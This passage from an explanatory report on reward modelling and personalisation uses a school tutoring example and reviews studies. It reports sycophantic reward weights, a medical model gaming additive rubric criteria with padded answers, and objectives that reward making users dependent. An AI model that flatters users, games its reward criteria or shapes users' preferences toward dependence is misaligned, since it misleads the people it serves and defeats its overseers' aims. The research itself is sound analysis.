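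The adjustments mostly did not affect one another. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but rewarding helpfulness more made some models more liberal, especially a Gemma model trained to be strongly conservative. Scores on general knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, although some trained models scored lower than the originals. These results are encouraging for a school that wants a tutor to give more hints without becoming less accurate. But the researchers adjusted only a few of the 89 weights, trained one model per setting, and did not test tutoring.

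They also tried what they call an infinite weight, which picks the response with the best score on one item and uses the rest of the reward only to break ties. This comes close to taking privacy out of the sum, as the school might want to do. A reply that pressed a student for her home address would then not be chosen, however many good hints it gave, if the pool contained a reply that didn't press her.

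### Labels that reward the wrong thing

Visible weights also help developers find mistakes in the judgments behind them. Gaebler and colleagues asked models to rate poems, mathematical solutions and arguments out of five after a user said she liked or disliked the text. A sycophantic model gives the same text a higher rating if the user said she liked it.

The sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so the reward would have encouraged flattery, which the constitution given to Gemma explicitly discourages. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers could see that Gemma's weight had the wrong sign and replace it with a penalty. This substantially shrank the gap between the two ratings for all three models, and also for arguments, which the researchers had kept out of training. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader made mistakes.

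The researchers also fitted a version that limited desirable behaviours to weights of zero or above and undesirable ones to weights of zero or below, and the results were similar. This version could suit the school well, because students and teachers may agree that doing the step for a beginner is a fault but disagree about how serious it is. The school could set the sign of each weight by agreement and estimate its size from people's choices.

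You often can't tell from a single response whether a model is flattering someone. If a student writes that she spent all weekend on a paragraph and the assistant praises it, the paragraph may just be good. Gaebler and colleagues therefore score three of the 89 items by comparing two responses. The grader rewrites the prompt without the remark about the weekend, gets a fresh response from the same model, and scores how much closer the original verdict is to what the student wanted to hear. Because two responses can differ by chance even when the prompt is the same, the researchers rely on averages over many comparisons.

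The researchers used the same technique for discrimination, removing a person's name and pronouns instead of an opinion. The models had to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers then reversed a growing share of the training judgments that went against gender stereotypes. Reward models that return only a total score learned the bias and passed it on to the models trained with them, even when those models recommended films. The rubric-based reward passed on much less. Its discrimination item records whether a recommendation changed with a person's gender but not which gender benefited, so no weight on that item could reward the stereotype directly.

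The comparison may somewhat overstate the rubric's advantage. The rubric was trained on 200 of the corrupted pairs and on uncorrupted rankings from the other experiments, while the other reward models were trained on 400 corrupted pairs. Training both kinds on the same data would show how much of the protection comes from the rubric itself. The protection also has a drawback, because a rubric can't learn good distinctions that nobody wrote into it any more than it can learn bad ones.

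### The judge is part of the objective

A judge still has to apply each rubric item or principle. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by applying the same lists of principles in different ways. Language models had inferred these principles from people's choices, as in Inverse Constitutional AI.

Suppose the school's list has three principles: leave the practised step to the student, be brief, and give complete answers. For a beginner's equation, the first favours the hint and the other two favour x = 5 with two lines of working. Weighting the principles equally selects the worked answer, but the school would get the hint if it ranked the first principle highest. A language model given all three will also choose between the two responses, by a rule that isn't written in the list.

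Clifford and colleagues compared these procedures on three datasets with six models. A language model given the whole list of principles agreed with a majority vote of the principles on only 73% of pairs, where chance would give about 50%. The language model predicted people's actual choices 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the vote. This may be because it filled gaps in the list with its own preferences, in which case some of its accuracy didn't come from the constitution.

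When the researchers discarded weak principles and rewrote others using cases where those principles had failed, agreement between the two procedures rose to 78% and their accuracy became almost equal, at 65.5% and 64.6%. Careful definitions therefore reduce how much of a principle's meaning the judge has to supply.

Changing the judge caused further disagreement. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72–73% of the time. The same model asked twice agreed with itself 81% of the time. Clifford and colleagues emphasise the gap between those figures, which suggests that models read the same words differently. But the 81% is at least as worrying, because it means that a model disagreed with itself 19% of the time, which is most of the 27–28% disagreement between models. Rewriting the principles did little to reduce disagreement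 between models.

The school's approved text is thus only one part of its objective, along with the judge, the judge's instructions and the rule for combining its verdicts. The school could have two different models each apply the text twice to the fifty exchanges it used to test its definitions. Teachers and students would then review the exchanges on which the verdicts differ. Some verdicts will differ because a definition is vague, and others because nobody has decided which term matters more. If the company that supplies the assistant later replaces the judge, the school should repeat the test, even if the constitution hasn't changed.

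### When easy criteria pay best

Even a consistent judge can reward the wrong behaviour if its scores are simply added up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this with medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with rubrics whose criteria a judge checked one by one. Another model then scored the results on both the kind of detailed rubric rewarded in training and separate physician-written criteria not used in training.

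The rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

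The reward explains this behaviour, because a reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether someone needs an ambulance and is much easier to produce. The researchers confirmed this incentive before training by editing 300 of the model's answers. Mentioning a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

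The same thing could happen with homework. Suppose four criteria have equal weight: the reply leaves the step being practised to the student, names the rule involved, says how to check the answer, and encourages the student. A worked solution that names the rule, explains the check and ends with praise meets three of them. An encouraging hint that names the rule and leaves the step to the student, but doesn't explain the check, also meets three. The two replies get the same reward, although only the hint does what the teachers asked for.

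*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response meets a condition such as delaying urgent care, whatever else it contains. If the school grouped "leaves the step" with "names the rule", the worked solution would drop from 3 to 2 and the hint would stay at 3.

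| Qwen3-4B, medical advice | Rubric score | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric: rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Whole checklist scored at once | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Other changes didn't help. Answers that were 42% shorter scored 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, and changing the weights gave a score of 25.3. Without this result, stakeholders might spend weeks negotiating weights when the problem is the use of a weighted sum.

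ProRubric is only a partial remedy, since its score of 36.8 is far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers point out that the untrained model gave cautious answers that missed most of the detailed requirements, so it isn't simply better. But ProRubric still adds up scores across groups, so a response can compensate for failing one group by satisfying the others. The effect of adding up the criteria also varied by subject. It lowered the corresponding score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing. Nobody has tested tutoring, where a list of small, polite, easily satisfied criteria seems likely to cause problems.

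A simpler option is to ask the judge for one score for the whole checklist. In the table, this worked as well as ProRubric in medicine but recovered much less in science. The school would also lose the separate weights that Gaebler and colleagues could inspect and correct. Their rubric also adds up its items, and it worked without an obvious collapse. One likely reason is that they selected responses from a fixed pool and trained on those. In the medical study, the model kept producing new responses and learning from their scores, which gave it many more chances to learn what scored well. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that a model might exploit their rubric in this way under stronger training. If the school's developers use reinforcement learning, they should group the criteria that must hold together and keep separate weights for the groups.

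### Rubrics that experts write

A rubric can start from a small set of expert judgments instead of a constitution. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, describe such a method from the investment company Vanguard. They used it to train a system that rewrites a user's question so that a search engine finds better documents.

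Experts reviewed about 100 pairs of a question and its rewritten version. They scored each pair 0, 1 or 2 on whether the search had found documents that answered the question, and explained their scores. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria and described what earns a 0, 1 or 2 on each. The criteria are preserving what the user wanted to know (weighted 0.35), naming the key people or things (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). Before training, the researchers checked that the judge's scores separated good rewrites from bad ones as the experts had. They used the same pairs the explanations came from, so the check provides little evidence of how the rubric handles new cases.

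With a reward based only on automatic search measures, the trained system found an answer in its top three documents 71.9% of the time, no better than using the original question. Adding the experts' rubric raised this to 74.0%. Changing the rubric's share of the reward from 15% to 45% made almost no difference. The gain is small, and the test used general knowledge questions, although the researchers designed the method for financial documents. They also warn that a few experts' blind spots can spread to everything the system does.

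Their results do show why a scale with several levels is useful. The training method generates eight responses to each prompt and learns from the differences between their scores. With a reward that recorded only whether the search had succeeded, all eight usually got the same score, and the model could learn from only 6.5% of prompts. The graded search measures alone raised this to 41%, and adding the rubric raised it only to about 44%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* similarly reports that merging the whole medical checklist into one pass-or-fail group left about two thirds of the sets of responses with no differences in score.

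The school could adapt this method using the diary exchanges it already has. Teachers and students would each grade a hundred replies from 0 to 2 on "supports independent learning" and write a line explaining each grade. The developers would use seventy of the replies to write a description of each level and keep the other thirty to test the judge. For the equation, a reply that asks the student what to do about the 7 might get a 2, one that tells her to subtract 7 but leaves her to divide by 3 might get a 1, and one that just gives x = 5 might get a 0. A reply that confirms her answer should also get a 2 if she has already written "3x = 15, so x = 5?", and the thirty test replies should include several like this.

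## How a system's picture of the user enters its objective

If a student types only "3x + 7 = 22", a judge has to guess whether she has already tried it on paper, however carefully the school has defined "supports independent learning". The school's other value terms need more or less information about her:

| What the judge must know about the student | Example terms | Where the judge can find it |
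|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The arithmetic is correct | The prompt and the response |
| What she asked for | Follows instructions; keeps it brief on request | Her message and settings |
| Her present state | Suits her ability; notices distress | Inference from her messages or records |
| How she changes over time | Doesn't make her dependent; doesn't shift what she wants | Her behaviour over weeks, compared with how she would have behaved without the assistant |

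A condition can change how much a judge has to check when applying a term. In the PRISM answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, one person wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested", so a judge would have to check whether the user had requested it. Another wanted the AI never to refuse to discuss a topic, whoever was asking. The school can sometimes replace an inference with a request, for example by adding a button that says "I've already tried this", although students who just want the answer will soon learn to press it.

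The 18% who objected to an AI that tries to influence users mostly wanted to make their own decisions or wanted the AI to be impartial. A judge can tell from one reply whether it pushes an opinion, but not whether a year of such replies has changed what a student wants.

### Where a wrong estimate does its damage

A judge or reward model uses an estimate of the user to score responses during training, and the deployed assistant uses an estimate of the user to choose a response. The two estimates may come from different models with different information.

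Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, give a formula for the deployed system. It holds some information about a user u, and for each request q in a subject area x it assembles a state C(u, x, q) from that information. The chance of a particular response o is then

p(o | q, C(u, x, q))

A system may store a preference and never retrieve it, or retrieve it without changing its response, so a correct note in a student's profile doesn't guarantee a suitable reply.

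With the teachers' original weights, the hint scored 0.92 and the worked answer 0.67 for a student new to the method. For a student checking finished work, the hint scored 0.68 and the worked answer 0.91. If the judge assumes that everyone who sends a bare equation is checking finished work, training will favour worked answers for all of them, including the beginners. Random mistakes do less harm. If the judge misreads one beginner in five, the hint still leads for beginners, by an average of about 0.15 instead of 0.25.

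Now suppose the judge is always right, and the assistant has learned to give hints to beginners and direct answers to students who are checking their work. It may still mistake a beginner who writes short, confident messages for someone checking, and tell her x = 5. The definition, the weights and the reward are all correct, but from outside, the reply she gets looks just like the result of a wrong weight.

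The two estimates can also differ because the judge has more information than the assistant. If the judge has class records and the assistant has only the message, training can only teach the assistant the response that scores best on average among students who send that message. With these scores, the hint scores higher on average if more than about 48% of those students are beginners, and the rest get the wrong reply. To avoid this, the school would have to give the assistant the records or let it ask, "Have you tried it yet?"

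### Learning a vector for each user

Developers can also try to learn the estimate from each user's choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced an influential way to do this. Their reward model adds a list of numbers z, the user vector, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b | x, z) = σ(r(x, a, z) − r(x, b, z))

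The method has five steps.

1. **Ask.** A user chooses between two responses in a few cases, from two to eight in the language experiments.
2. **Encode.** A language model turns each prompt and response into numbers. A smaller network, the encoder, combines the user's choices into a range of plausible values for z.
3. **Score.** The reward model takes a new response and a value of z drawn from that range, and outputs a score for this user.
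4. **Train.** Developers adjust the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

   E[log P(choice | z)] − β · KL(q(z | the user's choices) ‖ p(z))

The first part rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The second penalises the encoder for moving its range, q, away from a standard bell curve, p, which discourages it from memorising individual users. β sets the penalty's weight.
5. **Deploy.** Developers train the assistant to take z as an input, using these scores as its reward. A new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates her z, and the assistant uses it to tailor its responses.

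Comparisons don't determine how widely scores should range, so one user's scores may be far more spread out than another's. Poddar and colleagues therefore also tried replacing each score with an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the user would prefer that option to others in the data.

They tested the whole procedure only in simulations, such as one where a robot had to put a bowl where a particular user wanted it. With language models, they tested only the reward model. In one dataset, one artificial user always chose the more helpful response and another always chose the more honest one. A reward model built on GPT-2 correctly predicted about 75% of their choices with the user vector, compared with 50% for an ordinary reward model. With four types of user, the figures were 61% and 53%.

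In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the vector z can stop carrying any information. The reward model already gets a lot of information from the text of the prompt and response, so it can learn to ignore z, and the encoder then produces the same z for everyone. To detect this, they reversed all of a user's choices to create an imaginary opposite user. If the encoder gives both users the same vector, it has learned nothing about either. With four types of user, the older method failed this way at every value of β they tried.

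Their own method trains the encoder to give opposite users opposite vectors. The table shows how often each reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, predicted the preferred response.

| Reward model | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Variational preference learning | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 63.7% | 62.2% |

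The gain of about five points with four user types is useful, but the gain with two is small. A single reward can't beat 50% on pairs where two equally common types always disagree, so the two-type data probably included many pairs on which they agreed. The users were also artificial, since GPT-4's scores for qualities such as honesty determined what each would choose. The failure matters more to the school than the gain, because a student could answer eight questions about what she wants and then be scored exactly like everybody else.

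Real people have been harder to model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate what a population shares from what is particular to each person:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is the vector that represents a prompt and response, and V contains a few directions in that vector space, shared by all users. The weights w̄ are also shared, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. Setting δ_u to zero gives every user the same reward, so the change in accuracy shows what personalisation adds.

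Including δ_u did not measurably improve accuracy. Among 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, who had typically judged about 225 pairs each, removing δ_u changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. There was also no reliable benefit on PRISM, which had 1,029 people and far fewer choices from each. Estimating a new person's δ_u from five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than treating her as average.

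This doesn't mean people want the same things. When the researchers planted strong opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so their method can detect strong differences between users, though they acknowledge it may miss weaker or more complicated ones. A fixed δ_u also can't represent a student who wants answers on Sunday night and hints on Saturday, unless her messages show the difference.

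High accuracy can be misleading too. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for an earlier method had formatted rejected responses differently from chosen ones, with brackets and quotation marks, so the reward model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. After they fixed the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

### Why the numbers have no names

It would be convenient if the first number in a student's vector were her weight on independent learning and the second her weight on brevity. Nothing in the training makes this happen. Suppose her reward really is 0.4 × independence + 0.1 × brevity. It can also be written as

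0.25 × (independence + brevity) + 0.15 × (independence − brevity)

The vectors (0.4, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.15) therefore give every response the same score, as long as the directions they refer to change too. We can't tell from a teacher's choices which version is right, even though no teacher has asked for "independence minus brevity". Eldagla and colleagues show more generally that, for any invertible matrix M, replacing V with VM and the weights w with M⁻¹w leaves the product Vw unchanged. They therefore interpret only a user's overall direction, not the separate numbers.

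Attaching names afterwards is also unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues had language models write pairs of responses that differed in one quality, and used the pairs to find a direction for each quality. The directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical. For "repetition", two language models given the same instructions produced examples whose directions had a cosine of about −0.25, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

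The vector is also ambiguous because the choices behind it are ambiguous. A frustrated beginner and a strong student who has finished her exercises may both pick the worked answer every time and get similar vectors, although the teachers would want to treat them differently.

The school could avoid the naming problem by choosing the terms first and learning only how much weight each student gives them. It could then show a student a weight such as "brevity: 0.3" and let her change it. This approach would miss any preference nobody had named, and the school would still need a separate estimate of what the student can do.

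### Which version of the student?

An AI assistant that someone uses regularly can change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a user, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. She later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits, which would leave her satisfied in a way that might have horrified her at the start.

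Carroll and colleagues write θ for the state of mind from which a person judges what the system does, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the objective has to specify which θ does the judging:

- Initial reward: Σₜ R(θ₀), which judges every action by what she wanted at the start.
- Real-time reward: Σₜ R(θₜ), which judges each action by what she wants at that moment.
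- Final reward: Σₜ R(θ_H), which judges every action by what she wants at the end.

Suppose that in September a student scores a week of hints at 3 and a week of worked answers at 1. After one week of answers she is used to them, and from then on she scores answers at 5 and hints at 0. If she gets only hints, her scores don't change. The totals for a ten-week term are:

| Objective | Hints all term | Answers all term |
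|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 30 | 10 |
| Real-time reward | 30 | 46 |
| Final reward | 30 | 50 |

Two of the three objectives reward the assistant for getting her used to answers, although nobody told it to make her dependent. Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing systems resemble these two. A recommender system trained on clicks counts what each user wants at the moment of clicking, which is close to real-time reward. In standard RLHF, people judge a response after reading it. This is closer to final reward and may help explain why chatbots flatter.

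A shorter planning horizon helps in this example because answers overtake hints on real-time reward only in the third week. But it can make other problems worse. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and erodes the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it.

If a student arrives hating maths and wanting only answers, an assistant using initial reward would serve that preference all year, even though initial reward seems the safest choice for the school. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in", and they name educational assistants as a case where changing people for the better may be the main point. Initial reward can also push someone towards a life they will dislike. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his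 ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. One judges actions by the preferences a person would have developed without the system, which rules out helping her improve on those preferences. Another treats one version of her as authoritative, perhaps the fully informed one, but somebody has to choose which. In their own proposal, every version of the person must find the result at least as good as having no assistant. If both versions of the student would score a week without the assistant at 2.5, no mixture of hints and answers meets this requirement, and the school would have to switch the assistant off.

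They don't despair over this, since people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. The school can take a similar view, but it should openly ask students and teachers which self the assistant should serve. In September, for instance, it could ask students which of their later requests the assistant should question before granting.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose governing how preferences change instead of choosing one version of them to satisfy. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term identity and abstract values, and want changes to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. These conditions are sensible, but to apply them a system would need to know far more about a student, enough to judge whether her new taste for worked answers was a passing want or a considered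 change of mind. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that asking people about their preferences helps to create them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. The school's September questions may therefore change the student's preferences as well as record them.

### Five days with a personalised chatbot

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed people over several days to see what personalisation does to them. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, recruited adults online and randomly assigned them to three groups. Each day for five days, participants spent 15–20 minutes asking a chatbot for advice about relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The groups differed in what the chatbot had about them:

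- In the control group, it had nothing from earlier days.
- In the memory group, it had a summary of the previous conversations.
- In the survey group, it had a summary of a long questionnaire covering personality, politics, work, hobbies and life events.

Of 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference divided by a standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

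| Outcome | Result | d |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that responses were personalised | Higher than control in both personalised groups | 0.67 memory, 0.79 survey |
| Closeness to the chatbot | Rose with each session, equally in all groups | 0.19 |
| Willingness to follow its advice, first session | Lower than control in both personalised groups | −0.35 memory, −0.41 survey |
| Comfort with asking a human expert, after the study | Higher than control in the survey group | 0.29 |
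| Pieces of personal information shared | Rose faster per session in the memory group | 0.08 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted in a final task | More than control in the memory group | 0.17 |

Participants noticed the personalisation, but it had no clear effect on closeness, regret or the number of impossible suggestions they accepted. Using a chatbot every day seemed to matter more, since people in all three groups came to see it as more competent and useful. The memory group shared more without reporting more intimate conversations, which suggests that asking people how much they disclose may not be enough. But that result and the one on plausible suggestions were exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct them for multiple comparisons.

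Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people were less willing to follow advice at first because a chatbot that already seemed to know them felt intrusive. That can't explain why the memory group was less willing, because its chatbot had no memories in the first session. As the researchers mention in a footnote, both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies, and those instructions may have caused the difference.

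The study was designed to detect effects of about 0.3, so it could easily have missed smaller ones, and five days is short compared with a school year. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can compare kinds of personalisation but can't show how people would have changed without an assistant, which is the comparison Carroll and colleagues use to define influence. To make that comparison, the school would need a class that did its homework without an assistant.

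Akbulut and colleagues also say that their findings apply only to attributes participants had stated, not to ones the model inferred. The researchers could read and check the summaries. They told the chatbots not to reveal that they had the summaries and not to speculate further about participants. The model could still have estimated someone's age or mood from the way she wrote, and so could the control group's chatbot. The study therefore compares chatbots with and without written notes about their users. It doesn't show what would happen at the school if an assistant inferred from a student's spelling that she was eleven and simplified its explanations all year.

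## Ways of inspecting a user model, and how reliable they are

If an assistant mistakes a fourteen-year-old for an eleven-year-old, someone has to notice the error before it can be corrected, and the form of the user model determines who can notice. A student can read a written note about herself if the school shows it to her, but even the developers of a learned vector can learn little from its unnamed numbers. Activations exist only while the model is processing text, and recording them requires access to the running model. For most commercial assistants, only the company has that access, but anyone with the hardware can record the activations of a model with public weights.

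An assistant can have all three at once. If a student deletes a note that gives her age as "about eleven", the assistant may still estimate her age from her spelling.

### What a memory page shows

ChatGPT is an example of the readable kind. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings. One lets ChatGPT use saved memories, which are details a user has explicitly asked it to remember. The other lets it draw on past chats, although it doesn't retain every detail from them. According to AI Toolbox (2026), a software vendor's guide that cites OpenAI's help pages, users can also read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and check the sources listed under a personalised reply. The controls vary by plan and region.

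Removing a detail from a user model takes more work than reading it. Suppose a student mentions her dyslexia in a chat and later wants it removed. OpenAI warns that deleting the chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory created from it. She would have to delete both, then check the memory summary, her other chats, her uploaded files and any connected apps. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

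AI Toolbox reports that, according to OpenAI, the summary doesn't necessarily include everything ChatGPT's memory can draw on. If the summary mentions dyslexia, the student knows that ChatGPT has that information, but she can't conclude that ChatGPT lacks it just because the summary leaves it out.

### Inferences from people's own chat histories

A memory page mostly lists what people have said, but an assistant can infer much more. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish memories from inferences in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*. If a student asks for help with an email about homework she missed because her brother was in hospital, the assistant could store "brother was in hospital" as a memory and infer that she looks after him or is under strain.

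To find out how people react to such inferences, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that works from an exported ChatGPT history. A language model extracts facts from the user's messages and draws inferences from them in six categories, including identity, relationships and goals. Each inference links to the messages it came from. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users each picked one inference per category that stood out to them, and the tool added the remaining inference in that category that it had scored as most sensitive. Each participant rated twelve inferences, except one who rated eleven, for a total of 215.

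Participants were more curious than upset. They rated their comfort with the inferences at 4.0 out of 5 on average, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. The 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising were received worst, with an average comfort of 1.74. Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but they considered 23 of the 166 accurate ones not useful for the system to know. One participant, who mainly used ChatGPT for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

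Many of the mistakes came from treating a task as a fact about the person. When one participant pasted in a job description, the tool attributed a detail from it to the participant. It treated another participant's single request as a habit. A homework assistant would face this problem constantly, because students paste in exercises about farmers, soldiers and people with mortgages.

Participants wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences, and to keep some true ones but restrict who could use them. Some wanted inferences about a temporary situation to expire. They were fairly comfortable with the platform using an inference to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with advertisers (2.58) or outside tools that act on a user's behalf (2.34) using it. Monteiro and colleagues recommend showing the evidence for each inference, because participants used it to decide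 what to correct.

These reactions are milder than those in the STELA focus groups, where people in three of four communities objected to chatbots making assumptions about users. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were mostly daily users who knew AI well and had agreed to look at the inferences. The accuracy figure is hard to generalise, because participants chose half of the inferences themselves and people readily accept vague descriptions of their own character.

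The tool's main limit for an auditor is that it makes its own inferences. It shows what a language model could conclude from someone's chats, but Monteiro and colleagues say they can't tell whether ChatGPT had formed, kept or used the same conclusions. Finding that out requires access to ChatGPT's internals.

### Reading an attribute from activations

For each token (a word or part of a word) and at each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model from Meta, the list has 5,120. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

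p(attribute | h) = σ(θ · h)

Here h is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and σ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, and the weights for "under 13" were 0.9 and 0.3, the weighted sum would be 1.5, and σ would convert it to an 82% chance that the user is under 13. Researchers need many conversations with users of known age to find the weights.

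Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used such probes to show people a chatbot's model of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They couldn't find real conversations labeled with these attributes, so they generated 13,900 by having GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play users with a given attribute. They instructed the models to make sure each conversation reflected that attribute.

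The researchers added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute) after the last user message and trained "reading" probes on the activations at the final token. These probes were right 94–98% of the time on held-out conversations. "Control" probes, trained without the added words, were right 91–96% of the time.

They used the control probes to steer the model. Steering replaces h with h + Nv, where v is a probe's direction scaled to length 1 and N sets the strength. They asked the model 30 questions for each attribute under opposite settings, and GPT-4 matched the responses to the kinds of user they suited. It was correct for 93–100% of questions. Steering sometimes changed the information in a response as well as its tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the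 user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then tried the dashboard while asking the chatbot about a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The dashboard displayed the four estimates beside the chat, and in one condition participants could change them. Eight were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was so accurate. Five were uncomfortable with it, and seven worried about privacy. Participants still rated their desire to see the estimates 6.1 out of 7.

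Nearly half of the participants found biased responses, mostly by changing the settings. One man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got eight days after he set his status to low. A woman got better answers when she set her gender to male. She said it made her sad that the settings that gave better answers "didn't actually match my profile".

After six messages, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. The participants were very alike, though. All had degrees, and only two were over 35. If neither was over 64, a dashboard that displayed "adult, university, female" to everyone would have been right about 86% of the time. Across all messages, the estimates were also less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

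Chen and colleagues present the dashboard as an early prototype and compare it to the first fuel gauges in cars, which were unsteady but still showed whether there was petrol. The comparison assumes that the dashboard's readings reflect the model's actual internal representation of the user.

### How much the words give away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked that connection by testing how well a simple classifier could predict the attributes without looking inside the model. He trained the classifier on the same conversations, using only weighted counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. Its accuracy is the baseline a probe has to beat.

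| Attribute | Words alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Words alone, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% (97–99) | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| Gender | 92% (89–94) | 94% | 91% | 76% |
| Education | 97% (96–98) | 96% | 93% | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% (95–98) | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Every reading probe scores within the interval for words alone, and every control probe scores below the classifier. The user's messages alone gave 91–98%, so the cues were in what the role-played users wrote. For the last column, Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat conversations. Its score dropped, which suggests that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style of playing a woman or a pensioner.

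Garg also proposes a way to read any probe's score:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg sets the ceiling, the best score possible from the full input, at 100% here. For gender, the reading probe recovers about a quarter of the headroom, the gap between the floor and the ceiling. For education, the share is negative. Because the headroom is so small, a difference of one or two points changes this share a lot, so Garg relies on the direct comparison in the table.

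Some probes pass this test. In another study that Garg reanalysed, researchers had trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones about which number is larger, then tested it on Spanish–English translations. Predictions based on the words alone scored 49%, no better than guessing, while the probe scored 97%, so wording couldn't explain the probe's result.

The user attributes have had no such test. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish a user model nor rule one out, and that a decisive test would need conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away. The conversations would still need to contain clues, since the model has only the text to go on, but interpreting those clues would have to require some knowledge of the world. For example, if a student in England writes that she can vote in four years, a language model could work out that she is fourteen,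 but a word counter could not if the phrase was missing from its training data.

Chen and colleagues found that their probes were more accurate in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But accuracy would rise even if the model were only collecting words, because the final token starts with little information about the rest of the conversation and gathers it layer by layer.

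Garg's comparison casts less doubt on the steering results, because it concerns what a probe can read from a model and doesn't test whether the model uses that information. Changing the activations did change the responses, but it is less clear that ordinary differences between users change the activations as much as the researchers did. The live observations are also ambiguous. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard displayed "female", apparently because the chatbot took him for a woman. But the probe read activations that depended on the whole conversation, including the chatbot's own replies, so the dress suggestions may partly explain the "female" reading.

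### Using the model's own answers as the target

The school also needs a probe to predict the assistant's estimate of a student's age, even when that estimate is wrong. If the school trained the probe on students' real ages, the probe might correctly output fourteen for a girl whom the assistant was treating as eleven.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the model's own answers as the target. It uses two copies of the same model, whose weights never change.

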